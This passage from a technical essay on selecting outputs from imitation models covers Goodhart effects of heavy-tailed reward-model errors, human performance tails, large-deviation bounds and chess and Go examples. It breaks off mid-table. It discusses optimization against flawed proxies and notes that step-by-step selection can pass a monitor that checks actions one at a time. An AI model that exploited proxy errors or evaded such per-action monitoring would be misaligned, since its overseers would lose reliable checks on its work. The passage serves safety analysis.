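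One can also change the penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that penalizing χ² divergence, which is the order-2 Rényi divergence in another form, guarantees some improvement in the true reward. In its experiments, this penalty often beat KL and depended less on careful tuning. But the method is restrictive, according to a follow-up comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues. A model that cannot become exponentially likelier than its reference to reach any state is probably useful only if the reference is already capable. The same applies when the reference is a group of human demonstrators, since a divergence limit that excludes jackpots also excludes brilliant work that the demonstrators almost never produce.

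### Errors in the score

Suppose the score is the true value V plus an error X, and we keep only samples whose score exceeds t. Kwa and colleagues study how the average V of the kept samples changes as t grows.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. If the error X is independent of V and has a well-behaved heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average of V returns to what it was before selection. Theorem 6 covers independent errors with tails lighter than any exponential. In that case, if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit.

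Suppose we select for a high total of true value and independent error. If both follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the probability of either being 10 above its mean is about exp(−10²/2) = exp(−50). A total of 20 then has a probability of about exp(−100) if value and error contribute 10 each, but exp(−200) if one of them supplies everything. Most survivors therefore split the total roughly evenly, and true value rises. With a tail like exp(−√x), the even split has a probability of about exp(−6.3) and the single extreme about exp(−4.5), so the survivors have one extreme component, almost always the one with the heavier tail.

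To find the distribution of true values among the essays that pass a threshold t, the proofs multiply the original probability of each true value v by a factor proportional to P(X > t − v), the chance that the error X is large enough for the essay to pass. Suppose t is 1,000 and the error is Pareto with index 2. An essay with a true value of 3 needs an error above 997, which is only 0.6% more likely than an error above 1,000, so its quality barely raises its chance of passing. With standard bell-curve errors and a threshold of 10, a true value of 3 lowers the error needed from 10 to 7, which makes passing more than a hundred billion times likelier.

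Suppose two graders score student essays whose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first makes an error on every essay, drawn from the same bell curve. The second is exactly right 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise adds a bonus drawn from a Pareto distribution with index 2 and a minimum of 1.

| Lowest accepted grade | Mean true quality, constant small errors | Mean true quality, rare large errors |
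|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

As the minimum grade rises, the more accurate grader is better at first and then much worse. At a minimum of 5, about one essay in 21,000 passes, and nearly all that pass are ordinary essays with a lucky bonus. The school has then used 10 nats of selection and accepted a density-ratio cap of about 21,000 for an improvement of half a standard deviation. Selecting on a grade that measured quality without error would have achieved the same improvement with less than half a nat.

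A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the name, because ending up where one started isn't catastrophic. One reply was that a very capable system's unselected behavior might be a disaster. When the starting point is ordinary human behavior, the commenter seems right that returning to its value isn't catastrophic. But the safety guarantee is still weaker by a factor of 1/p, which depends on how hard we selected, not on what we gained.

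Neither theorem covers errors with exponential tails. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does so for best-of-n when true value has an upper limit and errors are independent. With Gaussian errors, the average true value climbs to its maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off between the original average and the maximum. For instance, if value is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the scale of the errors is 1, the average approaches 0.76. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the original average.

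True value can start to fall early. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536. Whenever the error had a finite standard deviation, they set the standard deviation of true value to twice that. With normal errors, true value rose steadily. In five of the six cases with log-normal or Student t errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples, which is only 4 to 6 nats of divergence, and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked near 100,000 samples. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably improved true value.

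### How heavy are the errors of real judges?

Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two *reward models*, networks that learn to grade text as people would. Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, and its scores roughly followed a bell curve. A smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and its scores also roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with more high values than a bell curve would produce.

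Sampling gives little information about very rare texts, so the paper also reports a search for inputs that Starling rates highly. The best one scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02. For this reward model, at least, the search found no text that would raise the average score much while keeping the KL divergence small.

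This is decent evidence of light tails over the range it covers. But 16,000 samples reach only about 9.7 nats, and the effects of a heavy tail may appear only beyond that. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is technically heavy-tailed. Best-of-n was still improving at 512 samples, although in theory the gain must eventually disappear. They also show that what happens in the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until n is around 1/δ.

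The measurements are also of the score, not its error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed score strong evidence of light-tailed error, because if the error were heavy-tailed, another heavy tail would have to cancel it out.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) finds that, among 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, many responses score close to the maximum for some prompts and almost none do for others. It calls the first case a heavy tail and the second a light one. This does not contradict the earlier findings, because its scores run from 0 to 1, and a score with a finite maximum cannot have a heavy tail in the sense of Theorem 1.

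### The independence assumption

Theorems 1 to 3 hold whether or not error and value are independent. The optimistic results require independence, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors seem to violate it. Earlier experiments had found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause this decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

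Light-tailed errors that average zero don't guarantee that selecting for higher scores raises V without limit. In a counterexample, Kwa and colleagues let V follow a standard bell curve. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is a bell curve with standard deviation 2, and otherwise there is no error. A very high score then most likely comes from an ordinary sample with a large error. They give the limiting average of V as 0, but it is actually 1, because among the samples with errors, those with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, and under a bell curve this advantage grows without limit as the score rises. Either way, the gain in V is limited. It would be unlimited if every sample had errors of standard deviation 2, so making the judge more accurate about excellent work has removed the unlimited gain. Theorem 6 works only because excellent samples get large positive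 errors as often as mediocre ones.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded true values. When errors follow bell curves with different spreads, extreme selection picks the true value whose errors have the largest spread, even if that value is below average. Yano and colleagues described the same competition between spreads for correct and incorrect answers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines the outcome, and they distinguish selection that becomes useless from selection that does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show how dependence between the true value and the error can produce harm. In their example, the true value is exponential and the error is Pareto, with large errors most common where the true value is small. Selecting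 for a high score then drives the true value to its minimum of zero. If the errors have index 2, each doubling of the threshold cuts the average true value to about a quarter, and if their tail is lighter, the average falls even faster. However, they found that correlation does not cause this harm when value and error jointly follow a bell curve. The true value then keeps growing in proportion to the threshold, as long as it varies more than the error.

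A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave a realistic example of dependent error, in which an expert judges research proposals. The expert's opinion is normally a good guide, but not if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Such an error is unlike independent noise because it appears only at levels of ability where nobody has tested the judge. This kind of error seems to me the stronger reason for caution, and it applies even if the reward model doesn't have a heavy tail.

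Dependence between the error and the true value can also help. Suppose a judge multiplies the true value by an independent random factor, and both are log-normal. The logarithm of the score is then the logarithm of the true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed, so selection raises true value without limit. The difference between score and value has a heavy tail, but Theorem 5 doesn't apply because that difference tends to be larger for better samples.

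### Heaviness depends on the units

Taking logarithms makes both of this section's heavy tails light. The log-normal becomes a bell curve, and the Pareto becomes an exponential. The Pareto jackpots that raised the mean from 2 to 22 raise the mean *logarithm* by only 0.00014.

Zhang and colleagues made the tail of a reward model's scores heavy by raising the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs, which never changes which of two answers scores higher. They then trained a language model on the transformed scores and measured its quality with a stronger reward model. Quality rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but mostly rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. Best-of-n would have picked the same answers before and after the transformation because it uses only the ranking, as Gui and colleagues stress.

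The right units depend on what the score is for. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading system, whose profits have a heavy tail. Compressing the profits into a fixed range would make the tail harmless, but a ruinous loss would then score about the same as a merely large one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip each reward to between −1 and 1.

Whatever the units, a given result keeps the same probability p and therefore the same rarity cost.

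## How are real human results distributed at the top?

The best-known evidence for heavy tails in human performance comes from *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012), which tested the old assumption in management research that job performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis fitted both a bell curve and a Pareto distribution to each of 198 samples, covering 633,263 people in total. The Pareto distribution fit better in 186 of the samples, as measured by the chi-square statistic, which grows as the data depart from the fitted curve.

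| Group | Typical measures | People | Samples | Pareto fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Papers in a field's top five journals, 2000–2009 | 490,185 | 54 | 54 |
| Entertainers | Award nominations, bestseller lists | 17,750 | 42 | 42 |
| Politicians | Elections won, time in office | 42,745 | 42 | 31 |
| Athletes, successes | Goals, wins, medals | 25,283 | 43 | 42 |
| Athletes, failures | Errors, penalties, turnovers | 57,300 | 17 | 17 |

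In the agriculture sample of 25,006 authors, 460 had ten or more papers. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about 35 authors at that level.

This is good evidence against the bell curve, but weaker evidence for a heavy tail. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only two curves, and an exponential tail, which is still light, also yields many more extreme results than a bell curve. Of the 8,976 people who had served in the US House of Representatives, 173 had served more than 13 terms, while a bell curve predicts at most 13 such members. A geometric distribution, the whole-number version of the exponential, predicts 100 if it has the same mean and every member has a 71% chance of winning each further term. The tail for the House therefore only has to be a little heavier than an exponential. For the agriculture authors, the geometric distribution predicts 32 with ten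 or more papers, hardly better than the bell curve, so their tail does look heavy as far as the data go.

### Does the choice of measure produce the tail?

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results may come from the measures. They list seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to infer the distribution of performance. It must reflect behavior, combine many behaviors, include the full range of performers and the full range of performance, cover a fixed period, compare people in similar jobs, and not be distorted by motivation. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, they show that measures that break one or more of these conditions can produce a highly skewed curve, while measures closer to meeting all seven tended to produce a bell curve.

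Many of the 198 samples break at least one condition. The Grammy sample includes only nominated musicians, and several of the sports samples contain only the top few hundred players. If we keep only the part of a bell curve above a cutoff that is past its peak, scores are most common at the cutoff and become steadily rarer above it, which looks more like a Pareto than a bell. Career totals also mix ability with career length. O'Boyle and Aguinis had tried to rule out the effect of career length by looking at single teams in a single season. The Pareto still fit better in 84 of 94 cases, although each team had only 9 to 30 athletes.

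Chambers (2016), in *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found that managers' ratings fit a bell curve while objective measures did not. Either side could cite this result as support. O'Boyle and Aguinis had excluded supervisors' ratings because companies often tell raters to spread their scores along a bell curve. Researchers have since shifted from asking whether performance follows a bell curve to estimating how heavy each distribution's tail is.

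Beck and colleagues seem right that these samples are not enough to establish how workers' overall performance is distributed. But their condition that a measure combine many behaviors would hide the distribution of individual results, which matters most for selecting from an imitator because best-of-n picks individual results. Adding up many independent results usually pushes the total towards a bell curve, even when the individual results are distributed very differently. A scientist's output over ten years may therefore have a much lighter tail than the scientist's individual papers.

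### Events with a finite limit

In sport, the same athletes' results can have a heavy tail or a bounded one, depending on what is measured. O'Boyle and Aguinis included the medal counts of 981 men who had won Olympic medals in track, and a Pareto distribution fit them far better than a bell curve. Running times, by contrast, seem to have a finite limit. Medals depend only on the order of finish, so a runner who is always a hundredth of a second faster than everyone else can win gold every time.

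Statisticians estimate such limits using γ, the shape parameter from extreme value theory. *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana, 2011) explains that γ is negative if there is a finite maximum and positive for Pareto-type tails. It is zero for both the bell curve and the log-normal, so we can't tell from an estimate near zero whether a tail is light or heavy.

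Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, applied the method to 25,244 times by 5,618 male sprinters between 1991 and 2023, with up to five annual bests for each man. It takes four steps:

1. Convert each time to an average speed and rank the speeds, with the fastest as number 1.
2. Keep roughly the fastest 5%, because the theory describes only the top of a distribution.
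3. Estimate γ from how the speeds bunch together towards the top. For men, it came to about −0.20.
4. Near a finite maximum, speed ≈ limit − c·rank^(−γ), where c is a constant. The speeds therefore lie close to a straight line when plotted against rank^0.2, and the limit is where that line reaches rank zero.

The line for men reaches 37.72 km/h, or 9.54 seconds. Einmahl and He repeated the calculation using between the top 3% and the top 7% of speeds, and the median estimate was 9.56 seconds, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 9.49. Usain Bolt ran 9.58 in 2009, which was still the record in June 2026, according to World Athletics' *What's your Ultimate?*. If the bound is right, no amount of selection among present-day sprinters could yield a time more than about 1% better than Bolt's. For women, the estimated limit is 10.34 seconds, the bound is 10.20, and the record is 10.49.

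*Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2006) estimated the best possible result in 28 events, and twenty years of competition have since tested those limits. A Tilburg University news release gives the limit for the men's 100 meters as 9.29 seconds, which nobody has come near. It also says the men's marathon record could improve by at most 49 seconds. Paul Tergat held that record at 2:04:55, so the limit was 2:04:06.

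Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London in April 2026, beating the limit by more than four and a half minutes. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) lists the next two finishers at 1:59:41 and 2:00:28, so all three men beat the limit easily.

Einmahl and Magnus said that their limits held only for the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time. Running shoes have since improved greatly. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) accounted for the new shoes, but still estimated that the yearly chance of an official marathon under two hours would not exceed 10% until 2025. A fitted limit thus describes one human distribution under one set of conditions. Under the 2006 estimate, a time of 1:59:30 would have had zero probability and infinite rarity, yet two men ran under two hours in the same race.

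### How much of a great result is skill?

A distribution of results across many people reflects both differences between people and differences between each person's attempts. In sprinting, the differences between people are large. In Einmahl and He's data, if one of a man's annual bests is among the 1,000 fastest, on average about 63% of his other annual bests are too. That share would be 4% if all the sprinters were interchangeable. It would probably be lower than 63% for single races, because annual bests leave out a sprinter's bad days.

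Scientific papers vary much more from one attempt to the next. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any one in between. In their model, a paper's citations after ten years are the product of two roughly log-normal factors. One is specific to the scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. The other is luck, which is drawn anew for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone.

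Suppose, under such a model, that the logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1 and that differences between scientists account for a fifth of its variance. A paper at the 1-in-1,000 mark then has 22 times the median number of citations. On average, only a fifth of its lead on the logarithmic scale comes from the author, so the author's factor is typically about 1.9 times the median and the other factor of 12 is luck. Someone who uses 6.9 nats of selection to find this paper, hoping for more like it from the same author, will mostly get papers with about twice the usual number of citations. An author whose *typical* paper reaches 22 times the median would be about one in 400 billion, a rarity of 26.7 nats.

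Luck can affect either the quality of a paper or its reception. An ordinary researcher may happen to have an excellent idea. An imitator that reproduces the paper also reproduces the idea, so in this case selecting for citations does select for better work. But a paper may also be cited more because an influential person happened to read it in the right week. This kind of luck acts like the errors in a score discussed in the previous section. If all the luck were of this kind, the paper with 22 times the median citations would be only about 1.9 times as good as the median paper. Citation counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two kinds of luck.

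Heavy tails can arise even without differences in quality. Perline (2005), in *Strong, Weak and False Inverse Power Laws*, discusses a model that the economist Herbert Simon published in 1955 to explain word counts, city sizes and incomes. When the model is applied to citations, each new citation goes to a previously uncited paper with some fixed probability. Otherwise it goes to an already cited paper, with probability proportional to that paper's existing citations. Papers that are lucky early therefore keep gaining citations, a process known as *cumulative advantage*. The resulting distribution is very close to a Pareto, with an index of 2 if half of all citations go to previously uncited papers. Selecting the most cited papers would then bring large gains in citations but no gain in quality.

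Citations and incomes surely reflect some skill, but many of the measures in O'Boyle and Aguinis's collection also leave room for cumulative advantage. A published researcher finds it easier to get grants, and an incumbent politician finds it easier to raise money. The Pareto tails in these data are therefore poor evidence that the quality of the underlying work has a Pareto tail. The argument that a little selection can produce strongly superhuman results requires a Pareto tail in quality.

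### Beyond the best person observed

The largest field in O'Boyle and Aguinis's study, urology, has 37,761 authors, so its data reach only about 10.5 nats. A perfect record of everyone alive would reach 22.8 nats, and a record of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would reach only about 25.3. Any estimate beyond the end of a sample relies entirely on the fitted curve.

Data from only the top of a distribution are especially misleading about its shape. In a 1958 example that other statisticians reused, the capacities of the ten largest steel producers in the United States and Canada seemed to follow a Pareto distribution. When Perline looked up the other 75 producers, a Pareto distribution no longer fit, but a log-normal fit nearly all of the data. Perline concludes that many, but not all, supposed Pareto distributions are log-normals or similar curves of which people had examined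 only the top.

Suppose the results of 10,000 people follow a log-normal distribution, and the logarithms of those results have a standard deviation of 1. We fit a Pareto distribution to the top 1%, choosing its index (3.3) so that the two curves agree at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 10,000. They disagree most near the middle of that range, where the Pareto predicts 10 people above a certain score and the log-normal predicts 12 or 13. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so we cannot tell from the sample which curve is right. The table extends both curves to higher results.

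| Result, as a multiple of the 1-in-10,000 level | Rarity under the Pareto | Rarity under the log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 (9.2 nats) | 1 in 10,000 (9.2 nats) |
| 10 | 1 in 20 million (16.8 nats) | 1 in 1.2 billion (20.9 nats) |
| 100 | 1 in 41 billion (24.4 nats) | 1 in 24 quadrillion (37.7 nats) |

At the highest level, the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than 500,000, and so do the density-ratio caps. If the base rate of catastrophe is one in a trillion, the chance of catastrophe after selection would be at most 4% under the Pareto. Under the log-normal, the bound would be far above 100%, so it would guarantee nothing.

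The cricketer Don Bradman's batting average is a real example of the same problem. He averaged 99.94 runs per dismissal in international matches, while the next-best career averages are around 60. In *Greatest GOAT of All Time?*, Downey fitted several curves to the averages of 3,438 players. Under a bell curve, about one player in 5.7 trillion would average as much as Bradman (29.4 nats). Under a Weibull distribution, whose tail is light but in this case somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, about one in 8 million would (15.9 nats).

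The cricket data do favor the Weibull. It follows the data closely for everyone except Bradman, while the bell curve is already wrong by a factor of about ten at an average of 60. Even so, the Weibull gives a chance of only 1 in 2,322 that at least one of the 3,438 players would do as well as Bradman. Perhaps a player this good appeared through great luck, or perhaps the true tail is heavier than the Weibull's and the other 3,437 players were too few to reveal it. On the fitted Weibull, an average twice Bradman's would have a rarity of 59 nats, but that estimate is unreliable because the curve already fits Bradman poorly.

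## How rare is superhuman performance that must be kept up over a long task?

Bradman's record was for a whole career. Good batsmen often score a hundred runs in one innings, but they can't keep it up over a career. Much useful work is more like a career than a single innings. Writing a large program takes hundreds of decisions, and a few lucky ones don't make up for mediocre choices everywhere else.

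In the simplest model, a task consists of T decisions, and the score on each is an independent draw from the same human distribution. The standard deviation of the average score is then that of a single score divided by √T. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the average must beat the human mean by half the standard deviation of a single score. Over 100 decisions, that margin is five standard deviations of the average, and the probability of exceeding it is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ (15.1 nats). Over 400 decisions, the margin is ten standard deviations, and the probability is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ (53.2 nats).

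### Cramér's theorem

The general rule for light tails comes from the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér, whose 1938 paper appeared in English as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018). For any level x above the mean,

P(average of T scores ≥ x) ≈ e^(−T·I(x)),

I(x) = the largest value, over λ ≥ 0, of λx − log E[exp(λ·score)].

The sign ≈ means that the logarithm of the probability, divided by T, approaches −I(x) as T grows. Over a long task, each decision therefore lowers the log probability by about I(x) on average.

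Half of the proof is a short argument for the upper bound. For any λ ≥ 0, exp(λ·(total − Tx)) is at least 1 whenever the total score is at least Tx, so its average is at least the probability of such a total. Because the decisions are independent, that average is E[exp(λ·score)]^T · e^(−λTx), and choosing the λ that minimizes it gives the upper bound e^(−T·I(x)).

For the other half, Cramér used the same exponential weighting that reaches the square-root ceiling, with λ chosen to make x the new mean. I(x) equals the KL divergence of the reweighted distribution from the original, so the most likely way to have an excellent long run is to be slightly better at every decision. For a bell curve, I(x) is m²/2 nats per decision when x is m standard deviations above the original mean. Half a standard deviation therefore comes to an eighth of a nat per decision, or 12.5 nats over 100 decisions and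 50 over 400. The exact figures are two or three nats higher, and this difference grows only like half the logarithm of T.

Cramér worked in insurance, where the total of many claims matters, and wanted to know how wrong the usual bell-curve approximation could be. According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), neither the law of large numbers nor the central limit theorem gives the rate at which the probability of beating the mean by a fixed margin shrinks. The central limit theorem only covers deviations that get smaller as T grows. If single scores follow an exponential distribution, averaging half a standard deviation above the mean over 400 decisions takes about 41 nats. The bell curve gives 53 nats, which makes the probability about 200,000 times too low.

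Cramér also required E[exp(λ·score)] to be finite for some positive λ, which excludes heavy tails. If scores follow a Pareto distribution with index 3, averaging twice the usual score takes about 10.5 nats over 100 decisions and 13.2 over 400. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would require 154 and 604. With the Pareto distribution, the most likely way to reach that average is one enormous success among otherwise ordinary decisions. That may be fine for an investor, but it isn't sustained high performance.

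### One person makes all the decisions

One person usually makes all the decisions in a task, and a skilled person is skilled throughout, but the calculation so far treats each decision as if a new person, picked at random, had made it. *Large deviations for exchangeable observations with applications* (Chen, 2004) describes the appropriate model, which first picks a distribution at random and then draws every observation from it. Here, each distribution represents a person, and the observations are that person's decisions.

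Let the pool contain N equally likely people, and let pᵢ be the probability that person i reaches the required average over the whole task. The overall probability p is the sum of all the pᵢ divided by N. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most N times as large, so

C ≤ log(1/p) ≤ C + log N,

where C is the rarity cost for whoever is most likely to succeed. Selecting the right person takes at most log N nats, however long the task. For everyone alive, that is 22.8 nats.

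If the required level is below the best person's average, C shrinks to almost nothing in a long task, because luck averages out. If it is above that average, the best person also needs luck, and by Cramér's theorem C grows in proportion to T. Biggins (2004), in *Large deviations for mixtures*, proves a general version, in which the rate (the negative log probability per decision) is the smallest possible sum of the rate for getting a given component and the rate for getting the result from it. With a fixed pool, the first of these is at most (log N)/T and disappears as T grows. Chen cautions that taking the best component can give the wrong rate when the range of components is unbounded, but a finite pool avoids this.

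This example has a million players. Each player's decisions vary around a personal average with a standard deviation of 1. The personal averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best player's average is 2.4 above the overall mean. The table gives the rarity in nats.

| Required average, above the overall mean | 100 decisions | 400 decisions | 1,600 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
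| 1 (a strong player) | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 (one of the best 30 or so) | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 2.9 (0.5 above the best player) | 28.9 | 67.0 | 217.7 |

If a different randomly chosen player made each decision, an average of 1 over 100 decisions would take 43 nats instead of 3.7. Over 100 decisions, about one player in seven beats the mean by half the standard deviation of a randomly chosen player's decision. If the decisions were independent, only one in 3.5 million would. Assuming independence therefore greatly overstates the nats needed for work that some available person could do routinely. Beyond the best player's level, the nats needed rise steeply. Even a margin of 0.1 over that player takes about 18 nats for 400 decisions and 67 for 10,000.

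The best player's best attempts also stand out less on longer tasks. That player's luckiest run in a thousand averages 0.31 above their usual level over 100 decisions, but only 0.03 above it over 10,000. Selecting the player takes 13.8 nats and selecting the run takes 6.9. Matching such a run therefore takes about 20.7 nats at any length, but beating it by a fixed margin takes more as the task gets longer.

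All of this depends on the pool having a best player. If ability followed the bell curve without limit, an average of 2.9 would take about 19.5 nats however long the task is, because the distribution would include someone who always plays at that level. Jermyn's biologists who are so capable that they are unlikely to exist would be such people. A smooth curve fitted to the demonstrators includes them, even though the human distribution does not.

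A person's decisions can also be linked by more than skill. The person may be having a good day, or may choose a plan early on that makes every later choice easier. In the original example with 400 decisions, if the decisions in each block of ten succeed or fail together, only 40 independent decisions remain. The rarity then falls from 53 nats to 7, though it still grows with the number of blocks. For a mathematical proof that needs one brilliant idea and a hundred pages of routine checking, T may be close to 1, in which case the proof's length is a poor guide to its rarity.

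### Ten wins against a chess engine

Chess provides a test with real numbers. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between ratings. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, a text from the international chess federation, gives a formula that closely approximates its official tables:

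expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the December 2026 list with 2804 points, and his two closest rivals were 12 points behind. Suppose a player rated 2800 faces an engine rated 3600. The 800-point gap gives the player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10²) = 1/101.

Ignoring draws, that is also the probability of winning one game, a rarity of 4.6 nats. This is about as rare as an essay in the top 1%, and might be luck. Ten wins in a row have a probability of (1/101)¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁰, which is 46 nats and too rare to plausibly be luck. People who call a chess program superhuman normally mean that it wins game after game. For large gaps, every 174 rating points add about one nat per game, so the rarity in nats is proportional to both the gap and the number of games.

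These 46 nats are for a player who is already about as good as anyone alive, so finding a better human can't reduce them. They correspond to the last row of the table above, where each further game adds to the total.

A less extreme demand is to match the engine by scoring at least half the points. Without draws, this takes 17.6 nats over ten games and about 164 over a hundred. Draws make both feats rarer. A player with an expected score of 1/101 per game might draw about two in every 101 games and lose the rest. That player would have to draw all ten games to score half the points, which takes 39 nats.

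The 3600 rating is only illustrative. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, which starts games from a different set of positions. These ratings come from games between engines, so they are not on the same scale as Carlsen's.

The formula is also uncertain for rating gaps this large. In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) calls the rating difference implied by a perfect score indeterminate and lists it notionally as 800. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports a rule change for players above 2650, under which a favorite more than 735 points ahead has an expected score of 100% and gains nothing by winning. Taken literally, that would make even one upset impossible. Arpad Elo, who devised the system, originally assumed that each player's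 performance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. Under that assumption, a player rated 800 points lower wins about one game in 430, and ten wins in a row take 61 nats instead of 46. The two curves differ by only 1.4 nats for one game, but the difference grows with every game, so a small error about the tail of a single decision can become a very large one over a long task.

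### Move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game became famous because it looked so unlike human play. The *AlphaGo* page of Google DeepMind, which built the program, gives the chance of a human playing it as 1 in 10,000, a rarity of 9.2 nats.

Google gave the same probability for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won a few days after move 37. Humans can therefore play moves this unlikely, at least once in a while.

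A low probability also doesn't make a move good. At move 37 there are about 325 empty points on the board. If 200 of them have a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a human will choose one of those points about one time in 50, and most such moves will be mistakes. The 9.2 nats measure the rarity of one particular move. The number of nats needed to select for quality depends on the probability that a human plays *any* move at least as good, which could be higher.

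A match contains hundreds of moves, and each rare move makes the whole sequence less likely. If ten moves each have a 1-in-10,000 chance given everything played before, the chance of all ten is 1 in 10^40, or 92 nats. Silver, Graepel and Hassabis (2016) report that AlphaGo's networks learned first from expert games and then by reinforcement learning, which can change which moves are ordinary for the program. AlphaGo therefore did not find its moves by sampling human play until an excellent one turned up.

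### Selecting at every step

A quantilizer can act on a whole task or on each action. The probability that a human would take a top-1% action a hundred times in a row is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. That is 461 nats in total, but only 4.6 per action. The calculation doesn't assume the actions are independent, because each 1% is relative to what humans would do given everything that has happened so far.

Each action looks human on its own, since people choose something from the top 1% once in a hundred decisions, so a monitor that checks actions separately may flag nothing. Checking the whole record should raise suspicion after three or four actions, because an ordinary person has about a one in a million chance of making three such choices in a row.

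If step scores are independent and follow a bell curve, selecting the top 1% at each of 100 steps raises the average score by 2.67 standard deviations. Selecting the top 1% of complete attempts raises it by only 0.27. Step-by-step selection gains ten times as much but takes a hundred times as many nats, as the square-root law implies. Even choosing from the better half at every step takes 69 nats over 100 steps and allows a density ratio as high as about 10³⁰.

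If the total budget is 4.6 nats, selecting complete attempts works better than selecting individual actions. Spreading the budget evenly over 100 steps means rejecting only the worst 4.5% of actions at each step, which gains 0.10 standard deviations instead of 0.27. This filter removes bad actions but does not favor excellent ones over average ones.

Selecting at every step is attractive because it needs so few samples. A school that wants a 30-sentence essay from an imitator can draw 100 complete essays and keep the best, for a divergence of 3.6 nats. Or it can draw 100 candidates for each sentence in turn and keep the best each time. Both methods generate 3,000 sentences, but the second has a divergence of 108 nats and a density-ratio cap of 10⁶⁰. With brute-force selection of complete outputs, each further bit doubles the number of samples needed, which protects against extreme rarity.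 Selecting at every step removes that protection, and the school only needs a way to score unfinished essays to do it.

A player's skill affects all of their moves, so reaching the level of the best available person doesn't require selection at every step. After a few excellent moves, a good imitator will predict more strong moves without further selection, because the earlier moves are evidence of a strong player. Selecting the top 1% again would mean taking the top 1% of what a strong player would do, so the standard keeps rising. To match the best of N available people, it is enough to select that person once and then imitate them faithfully, which takes at most log N nats of selection for the whole game.

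The joint cap of 10²⁰⁰ can make step-by-step selection look worse than it is. Suppose a catastrophe always comes from one identifiable action, and in *every* position a human's chance of taking such an action is at most ε. Selecting the top 1% raises this chance to at most 100ε per step, so the chance of catastrophe over 100 steps is at most 10,000ε. If ε is one in a billion, that is at most one in 100,000.

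Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. After fifty actions from the top 1%, the system will probably be in a situation that no demonstrator ever reached, so the human record gives no direct evidence about ε there. Some harms are also not caused by any single action. A trader can make a hundred defensible trades, each slightly riskier than usual, and end up with a position that ruins the firm. Only the joint cap applies to such harms.

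## What have experiments on selecting from imitators and language models found?

The calculations so far assume that we can sample from the human distribution exactly. Experimenters have to sample from a trained network instead, and they usually select with an imperfect score. Both affect how much each nat of selection improves performance.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple computer games: Mountain Car, where the player rocks a weak car back and forth until it can climb a hill; Hopper, where the player makes a one-legged robot hop forward; and Video Pinball, an Atari game. Carey ranked the recorded episodes by a deliberately flawed score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to imitate the play in those episodes.

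| Game | Flawed score | True score | Episodes | Left at q = 0.01 | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
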